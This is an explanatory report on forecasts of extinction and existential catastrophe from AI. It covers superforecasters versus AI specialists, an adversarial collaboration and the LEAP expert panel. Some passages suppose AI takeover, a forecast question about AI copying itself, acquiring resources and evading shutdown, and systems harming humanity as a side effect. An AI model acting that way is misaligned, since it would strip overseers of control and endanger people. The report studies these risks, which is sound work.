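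Many participants gave low estimates for extinction because killing everyone would be difficult. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated tribes may number about ten thousand people, twice as many survivors as needed to avoid extinction under the tournament's definition. On this view, an AI system fighting for control would have no reason to hunt down villagers who could not threaten it. Others replied that it might kill them unintentionally. One team imagined a system that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined one that cooled the planet to suit its computers.

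The argument about remote survivors is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe. But it barely weakens Ord's estimate, because scattered villagers who survived a takeover would not control humanity's future.

Other arguments apply to both outcomes. The more optimistic forecasters expected people to keep AI away from critical systems, regulate it successfully and fight back if it attacked, and they thought AI could help with safety research. The more worried ones expected companies and armies to hand control to AI because that would be much more efficient. They also thought that safety work was falling behind and that one careless developer might be enough to cause a disaster. Knowing how a language model works does little to settle these disagreements about how institutions behave under pressure.

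### How far does the superforecasters' record reach?

The superforecasters got their name in a large geopolitical tournament, which Tetlock, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014). IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set questions on matters such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. Thousands of volunteers answered them for the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Mellers ran. Each year the project picked out the most accurate 2% as superforecasters, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

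Extinction by 2100 is a different kind of question because it is decades away, it concerns a technology that did not yet exist when the forecasters answered, and most of them thought it very unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that most evidence about good forecasting comes from events with a 20% to 80% chance of happening. Nobody has shown that people who can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance in an election can also tell 0.4% from 3%, or one in a thousand from one in a million.

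Superforecasters' experience is still relevant, because the risk from AI depends partly on how governments, armies and companies will act, which is closer to what they normally predict. They may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists who have discussed the same danger for years. But Karger points out that if AI is changing the world very quickly, only people at the frontier may understand it well enough to predict its effects.

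The objection is a good reason not to treat 0.38% as established, but it does not make 3% more credible, because the AI specialists had no long-run forecasting record either and were not chosen for accuracy on short-run questions.

The true risk could also lie outside the range between the two medians. When Karger was recruiting, three superforecasters told him that they did not think these risks were serious and would not enjoy forecasting them. Those who took part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried specialists may have been too busy working on the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them.

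Some people have to choose a number anyway. The economist Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available for biological catastrophes, but stresses that this does not make them correct. His results depended heavily on which group's numbers he used. Karger advises people in this position to do the calculation with both. A government that would restrict AI if its extinction risk were above 0.1% could act without deciding which group to trust, because both medians are higher than that. If its threshold were 1%, the two medians would lead to opposite decisions, and the tournament's results would not show which group to believe.

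## A structured debate between sceptical and worried forecasters

After four months of argument in the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still eight times the superforecasters'. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for support for what they already believed.

Participants offered more ordinary reasons. One wrote that comments and chat messages dwindled as the tournament went on. Another recalled that everyone had been taking part for months by the time the two sides met, and that nobody had to post on the forum at that stage. Participants on both sides also doubted the debate's quality. A worried participant had spent so long among like-minded people that he was unprepared to explain his view to anyone who thought AI was mostly hype. A sceptical participant thought most of the worried camp had only a superficial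 understanding of machine learning.

If poor discussion kept the estimates apart, better discussion should have brought them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

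### Eight weeks of argument

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The researchers also recruited 11 specialists whom they expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended or approved these specialists. Because the researchers selected the two groups to disagree, the study could only test whether the gap between them would shrink, not measure how far informed people disagree in general.

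Over eight weeks, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the study and the worried group spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and tried to summarise that person's views. The sceptics also read the case for AI risk, and most of them questioned outside experts on it. The worried group had no comparable extra reading, so the study tested more thoroughly whether the sceptics would change their minds than whether the worried group would.

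The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers used a narrower definition than Ord's, counting only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse". In such a collapse, the population stays below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
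| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate caused little of this movement. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

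Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result very well either. At the end, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out one notable omission. The worried group's own list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version of that list left it out. Soares made the same point against Carlsmith's chain of premises, and it reverses the sceptics' own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

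Failure to persuade is also fairly common. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars who had taken part in such projects were asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described a change, 24% described none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the 2023 participants mostly read and talked, so they had less reason to change their minds.

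### Looking for evidence that would change minds

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which future events would change people's estimates. They chose 33 questions from about 250 ideas for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each. Nearly all 33 were about events that might happen by 2030. Four questions got longer forecasts of about an hour each.

Participants estimated how likely each event was, and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers could then calculate the risk if it didn't happen, because the two possible risks, weighted by their chances, must average out to the person's present estimate. Suppose someone's present estimate is 20%, and they give an event a 35% chance and would go up to 28% if it happened. If it doesn't happen, their estimate must fall to 15.7%:

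(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 0.157

The same rule limits how much a sceptic can expect the answer to any question to change their forecast. Someone who now says 0.1% can't consistently believe there's more than a 10% chance that they'll later say 1%.

The researchers then paired every sceptic with every worried participant and calculated how much of each pair's disagreement should disappear, on average, once they learned the answer to a question. The last column below shows the result for the median pair. A minus sign means the answer should increase their disagreement. The other figures are group medians.

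| Event by 2030 | Chance (sceptics / worried) | Risk of catastrophe if it happens (sceptics / worried) | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 1% / 25% | 5.4% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% / 11.5% | 0.2% / 40% | 2.1% |
| The computing power needed for top results in a major area of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 2% / 15% | 0.3% / 32% | 1.4% |
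| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 5% / 30% | 1% / 28% | 0.6% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20% / 10% | 0.12% / 20% | −1.6% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their risk estimates have halved | 3% / 20% | 0.1% / 6% | −10.3% |

The question about what testers, such as the evaluation group METR, would find was among those expected to reduce disagreement most. In the median pair, the sceptic starts at 0.2% and the worried participant at 22.9%, and the answer would close about 1.2 points of that 22.7-point gap on average. If testers find nothing by the end of 2030, the gap narrows because the worried participant comes down to 19.4%. If testers do find these abilities, the worried participant goes up to 30.5% and the sceptic barely moves, so they disagree more.

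Even this small convergence depends on the researchers' use of 22% as the probability of the event, a compromise between the sceptic's 15% and the worried participant's 31.5%. By their own forecasts, neither participant expects their estimate of the risk to change on average. The gap narrows because, at 22%, the bad news arrives less often than the worried participant expects. The question about alignment researchers widens the gap for the same reason, but it concerns good news. The sceptics think that news is very unlikely, which lowers the compromise probability, so it arrives less often than the worried participant expects.

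Of the events that could happen by 2030, each group would learn most if people it already trusts changed their minds. The sceptics trusted superforecasters, and the worried group trusted alignment researchers. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that this is simple deference, since a trusted person who changes their mind has probably seen something new. But of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers, seven would entirely ignore a change of mind by those researchers.

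Several popular topics had little effect on the forecasts. The median participant on each side would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before release. The groups disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The worried group put the chance at 43% and the sceptics put it at 2%. But of the 22 participants, ten thought such growth would point to a higher risk, while eight thought it would point to a lower one because it might show that people can control very capable AI.

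Most of these questions can resolve "yes" early but cannot resolve "no" until 2030, and much of the convergence the researchers expect from the METR question depends on a "no". An early "yes" may change very little. For instance, if AI solves the mathematical problems, the sceptics' median would be 0.12% and the worried group's 20%, the same as at the end of the study.

Learning several answers together might change people's forecasts more, but the researchers didn't ask about combinations. The conditional forecasts are also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the worried group's median risk was 37%, assuming AI had caused two deadly disasters, the second larger than the first. The median was 17% on a similar question that they considered for about an hour.

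### Where the groups agreed

Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90% and the worried group at 88%, so the sceptics' low estimates of existential risk don't come from doubting that such AI will arrive.

The two groups also gave similar estimates of the chance that AI does severe harm within the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the world's population and a collapse in how people rate their own lives. The groups disagreed mainly about when such harm would happen.

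| Severe harm from AI | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| None by 3023 | 70% | 60% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to 100%.)

The groups agree less than their totals suggest, because they had different harms in mind. The worried group gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, 600 times the sceptics' 0.02%. But the sceptics gave a higher chance that people would misuse AI in ways that make life much worse, at 4% against the worried group's 2%. Forecasts for 3023 are also even harder to trust than forecasts for 2100.

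The difference in timing still matters for priorities. If the danger is mostly centuries away, people have longer to prepare for it. And in Thorstad's model, reducing this century's risk is less valuable if the danger lasts for many centuries.

The sceptics did not find their numbers reassuring either. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% chance and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies.

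### Takeovers that people survive

One reader objected that the study's definition covered only about a quarter of the existential risk he expected from AI takeover. He thought AI systems in control of the world would probably run a booming economy and keep some people alive. Humanity would have lost its future in Ord's sense, but neither the population nor world output would fall far enough to meet the study's definition. The researchers replied that they had wanted a definition closer to Ord's but could not find a satisfactory test for an unrecoverable dystopia. Their worried advisers had thought extinction and collapse covered enough of the risk.

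The definition affected at least one forecast, because a worried participant lowered their estimate after deciding that a takeover was more likely to leave people alive. The gap between the group's 20% and Ord's 10% also understates how much more pessimistic the group was, because its figure covers fewer outcomes and a shorter period.

But the definition can't account for most of the gap. Multiplying the sceptics' 0.12% by four, as the reader's estimate would suggest, gives only about 0.5%. The researchers also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group said 32% and the sceptics 1%, so the ratio between their estimates was 32 rather than about 170. Part of the original disagreement was therefore about whether a few people would survive, but the two groups still disagreed widely on this broader question.

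That check doesn't fully answer the objection, because a takeover might kill hardly anyone. The closest evidence comes from a question about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Some participants thought such a change could be good, so these answers aren't forecasts of catastrophe, but they do show that the groups disagreed about control as well as deaths. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robotics would lag behind software, and that society would hold back some systems even after they were built.

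### Different starting points

Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that something would soon wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that events rarely unfold as a many-step theory predicts. The worried group thought the more extraordinary claim was that people would remain safe alongside something more intelligent than themselves, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived. They thought base rates from ordinary technologies were a poor guide to AI.

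Readers of the institute's summary argued over who had the burden of proof. One suggested that the worried group had to rely on long theoretical arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen. Another replied that needing such arguments doesn't make them any more reliable, and that their failure to persuade people with a good forecasting record is a strong sign that they are too weak.

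That objection is weaker because the researchers had picked the sceptics from people who had already spent four months in the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so they were likely to resist the same arguments again. But the researchers had selected the worried group just as firmly for its views, and the sceptics' arguments did little to change them.

A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 830, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't to move from the first estimate to the second. A worried forecaster would need equally strong evidence to move the other way. In two months of reading and conversation, neither side found evidence nearly that strong.

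This suggests that the evidence available in 2023 was too weak to override people's starting assumptions, so both medians mostly reflect those assumptions. It doesn't show which group is right, or that the truth lies between them. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concludes that some of the most important issues will stay highly uncertain and that people will have to decide how to act anyway, whether they use one probability or a range. Dramatic events may not settle the disagreement either. Even if AI caused two deadly disasters of increasing size by 2030, the median sceptic would put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 1.3%.

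## How the forecasters have done since, and what newer panels say

The 2022 tournament also asked about events only a few years away, so researchers can now check part of the participants' record. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, on subjects such as AI tests, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and clean energy. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of the forecasts with the outcomes.

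Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on particular tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual result.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
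| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplied together, these ratios come to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the specialists understood the pace of AI better if the four results were independent. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so the evidence is much weaker. The specialists were surprised too, with a Brier score of 0.84 on their olympiad forecast, close to the worst possible score of 1. The superforecasters scored 0.95.

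Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on energy.

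Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

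The institute also sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on these questions. The most accurate group's estimates of the risks by 2100 were not consistently higher or lower than the least accurate group's.

### Pace and danger

People had used the superforecasters as an outside check on the specialists' higher estimates of extinction risk. They trusted this check because of the superforecasters' record, but on the pace of AI that record is now worse than the specialists'.

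But an estimate of extinction from AI depends on both when very capable systems will arrive and what happens once they do. Test scores are mainly evidence about the timing. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% even assuming AGI arrives by 2070, while the specialists said 6%. Someone who thinks the superforecasters were completely wrong about when AGI will arrive, but right about the danger once it does, would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate to only about 1%.

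The errors may still be relevant to the danger. The sceptics in the 2023 debate relied partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly. If superforecasters underestimated AI progress for the same reason, that assumption deserves less trust in forecasts about AI, including forecasts of its effects on society. However, "nothing will change" was a good rule for most of the 38 questions. The results justify moving some way towards the specialists' view of the danger, but nobody can say how far.

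Forecasters who worry about AI also have a mixed record. The research group Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter on AI, predicted what would happen in 2025. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Half expected such machines by 2030.

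| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

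The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well, though only one year ahead. They were less accurate about AI's effects in the world, and their errors were not always in the direction one might expect from worried people. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. People who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

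Accurate forecasts of AI test scores are weak evidence that someone can judge how likely a catastrophe is, because a catastrophe is an effect in the world rather than a test result.

### A larger and broader panel

The tournament had about 30 AI specialists, many of them from circles where concern about existential risk is common. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a larger project, LEAP, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes as a series of monthly surveys of experts, superforecasters and the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the second survey. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

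This panel is less open than the tournament to the criticism that its experts come from a narrow pool, because most of them do not study existential risk for a living. They are still self-selected, since they all agreed to answer questions about AI every month. They also have to explain their forecasts in writing, so readers can see some of the reasons they disagree.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI demandingly, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour.

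The median superforecaster and the median expert both gave it an 80% chance. If it happens, the superforecasters' median year is 2047 and the experts' is 2050. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected "advanced AI" in 2060, fourteen years later than the specialists did. The definitions and the people differ, but the gap in timing seems to have closed.

An earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that when they didn't, the experts usually predicted more progress. By spring 2026, the superforecasters sometimes predicted faster progress than the experts. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, by 2028, while the experts said 2030. Both groups had also raised their forecasts of how important AI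 will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is 8 and agriculture is 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Catastrophe if progress is slow or rapid

In May and June 2026, LEAP asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, using the tournament's death threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

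The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' answers when given no scenario. It also introduces AIRO, a project that takes the median forecast of four leading AI models on much the same question.

| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
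| LEAP experts, no scenario given | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Four AI models, no scenario given | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' estimate of 5% falls between the 2.13% that superforecasters gave in 2022 and the 12% that AI specialists gave that year. The broad panel in 2026 is therefore less worried than the small group of specialists was four years earlier, despite AI's progress since then. The most likely reason is that the panel includes different kinds of people.

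The experts' 10% for rapid progress is not comparable to Ord's 10%, because they were assuming extremely capable AI by 2030 and estimating the chance of mass death, not existential catastrophe. The 2% for slow progress includes the possibility that such AI is built later, since "slow" describes only where AI stands in 2030, and most of the panel expects AGI this century.

The institute's summary gives median forecasts of catastrophe only for the experts, but it also reports the superforecasters' view of smaller disasters. They saw a 70% chance that AI causes an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. The superforecasters and experts both thought failures in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks were the most likely causes. So superforecasters do not generally think AI is safe. In 2022 they doubted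 that harm on this scale would grow into something that kills a tenth of humanity, and LEAP's panelists still disagree about whether it would. Some of them expect early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything so large can happen.

Even assuming rapid AI progress, the experts expect less upheaval than the tournament's AI specialists did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, their median forecast for growth in advanced economies in 2050 is 5% a year, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The specialists in 2022 gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year this century. Someone who expects a richer but still recognisable world has less reason to expect people to lose control of AI. The experts also thought rapid progress would add ten years to American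 life expectancy by 2100, compared with slow progress, so a government that tried to avoid the rapid scenario would give up that expected gain.

The AI models' higher numbers are harder to interpret. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute takes them seriously because an AI model matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench, in July 2026. But Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers don't yet know how far that success carries over from ordinary forecasting questions to unusual ones. Whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 is an extremely unusual question, which was also the problem with relying on superforecasters. The models may also be partly repeating what people have written about the risk, as Kauk suspected of earlier models.

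### Disputes over the wording

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of that year, that each one best matched reality. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

This drew an objection from titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, because a share of a panel is not a probability. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the share is:

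0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her answer would be 36%, and a reader who took it for her probability of rapid progress would overestimate that probability by 13 points. Many panelists probably never did this calculation and simply gave their own probability. One superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question in that way, but nobody can now tell which question each of the others was answering.

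The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so the institute asked what the panel will say, which can be scored, rather than asking about progress directly. Karger added that this was one question of many and that the report's main findings had other support. titotal accepted both points but would also have asked people for their own probability, because most readers want to know that.

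Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that the slow scenario was too ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher, and panelists had no slower option to choose, which could lead them to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The complaint is fair about the robots, but in mathematics AI had gone well beyond the role of a capable assistant by the end of 2026.

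The 2026 question about AGI has a milder version of the same defect, because it asks whether most panelists will agree that AGI exists. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of judging correctly either way, should answer 82%. The 80% may therefore slightly understate how likely panelists think AGI is. The catastrophe questions avoid this problem because they ask about deaths, but the answers still depend on how each person pictures "slow" and "rapid".

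Good Judgment objected to how the institute summarized a different result. In early 2026 the institute called superforecasters the "most bullish" group because their median forecast was that AI would beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028, ahead of the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* replied that many of them had also said such a win would mean little. The benchmark compares AI with human forecasts from 2024, and many of its questions are about weather, sports and financial data, where machines have an advantage. The full report included these doubts, but the summary left them out. The complaint seems justified, though Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Even the superforecasters' 2028 forecast was probably too cautious, since an AI model matched them in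 July 2026.

### LEAP's forecasts and the events of 2026

The most striking test so far comes from the survey of August and September 2025, which asked for the chance that AI would solve, or "substantially assist in solving", one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million per solution. The experts' median was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

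OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge guided the search himself but credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

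The panel had given a 10% chance to something that happened twice, more than a year before the deadline. The prize rules may partly explain the low forecast, since they require at least two years between the publication of a solution and an award. Many of those who gave low forecasts cited this rule and thought it made the early dates nearly impossible, whatever AI could do. If the question requires an award, these solutions could not count until late 2028.

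Other panelists doubted AI's ability because, they wrote, the problems needed deep new concepts that the current kind of AI could not produce. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about these problems. Those who gave high forecasts often relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one within a year and a half. The first solution came about twenty months later, from a rival.

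A single surprise is weak evidence of poor calibration, but this one points the same way as the four AI tests in the tournament. It surprised experts and superforecasters equally, so it gives no reason to prefer one group to the other.

Some of LEAP's other forecasts look better. In spring 2026, the experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person about three and a half hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours.

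Both groups also gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey ended, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not meet the forecast's terms, because the models had already been released, but it suggests that governments may act quickly, as many of the more optimistic forecasters had assumed.

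The Riemann proof gives LEAP's experts more reason to change their estimates of the danger than it gives the forecasters in the 2023 debate. Neither group's median in that debate would have moved if AI solved novel mathematical problems, but LEAP's experts tie the risk to the speed of progress. If one of them accepts the medians of 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress, ignores the moderate scenario, and raises the chance of rapid progress from 25% to 50%, the estimate of catastrophe by 2100 rises from 4% to 6%.

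### Updating the superforecasters' estimate

A rough way to update the superforecasters' 2022 estimate is to keep their view of the danger and change only the timing. If the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 is now about 60%, their 1% for extinction in that case gives:

0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, or 0.6%

The 60% is an assumption based on the LEAP experts' forecasts, not a number any group gave. The experts see an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. Multiplying the two gives 60%. The superforecasters' median year is slightly earlier, so a similar figure is a reasonable guess for them.

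This 0.6% is higher than the superforecasters' original 0.38%, and nearly three times the 0.225% that those who answered the follow-up question had given in the tournament. It is still about a seventeenth of Ord's 10%.

The 0.6% is too high in two respects. The 2026 definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so it is easier to meet than the 2022 one, and the 1% includes extinction from causes other than AI. The 0.6% is too low in another respect, because it leaves out any risk if AGI comes after 2070 or never. The superforecasters also gave their 1% in 2022 and may have changed their minds about the danger since.

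The LEAP experts' forecasts imply a similar estimate. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 5%. If extinction is still about a fifth or a quarter as likely as catastrophe, as the tournament's medians suggested, the chance of extinction from AI by then is a little over 1%.

The choice of outcome matters more than the new dates. On the same assumption about AGI, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying that by 60% gives 3.6%, which is just inside Ord's range of 3% to 30%, although it covers 80 more years than his estimate. By contrast, even certainty that AGI will arrive by 2070 would raise the 0.6% only to 1%. To reach 10% with a 60% chance of arrival, a forecaster has to believe that the chance of catastrophe is about 17% if AGI arrives.

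## Whether such forecasts can be checked, and whether they run too high

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by pointing to similar past cases, calculating the probability from a reliable model, or pointing to a record of accurate forecasts. They think none of these works for extinction from AI, and that a sceptic therefore has no good reason to prefer an estimate of 1% to one of 1 in a million. They repeated the argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute.

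### Past cases

AI has never caused an extinction, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this makes AI extinction different only in degree from other events people forecast. No event has a single correct reference class, and analysts always choose one partly by intuition. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending on which past accidents the insurer counts, but that estimate is still accurate enough to set a premium.

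Political events are harder to forecast from past cases. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could still compare it to past failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction from AI is far more unusual. People compare it to animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in judging whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

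The concession weakens their first premise, because if similarity is a matter of degree, a poor reference class still provides weak evidence. Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave average risks from 0.005% to 6.7%. That range is too wide to settle much, but anyone who puts the risk at 99% or one in a billion has to explain why all those comparisons mislead. There is also no obvious point at which a risk becomes too unusual to estimate. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that one can treat "speculative risk" as a separate category and give it lower priority.

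Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that forecasters can reason usefully about events with no clear reference class. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some commentators wrote that it would not happen. On Metaculus, the forecasting site where Hickman works, the combined forecast of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion began. One success chosen afterwards can't show how often such forecasts fail. The forecasters could also see an army gathering at the border, and an AI takeover may have no equally direct warning sign.

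### Models

A reliable model can yield a probability even for an event that has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a story in which Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three, because he has worked out that the suspect is searching six plaster busts, one by one, for a hidden jewel. Scientists have similar models for asteroid impacts. For AI, the outcome depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a trusted model of either. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by comparing it with the human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions shaky, and such estimates would not show whether people can control AGI.

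This premise is better supported. Carlsmith's six steps look like a model, but every input is a judgment. Even a good model can't be used to calculate the probability that it is wrong, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks that probability often matters most for unlikely disasters.

However, a model can show whether someone's beliefs are consistent. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts existential risk from AI at 1 in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk estimate to 1 in 1,000 if it happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of facing a risk of 1 in 1,000 already contributes 1 in 100,000 to the present risk, ten times the sceptic's total. Estimates that pass this check may still be badly wrong.

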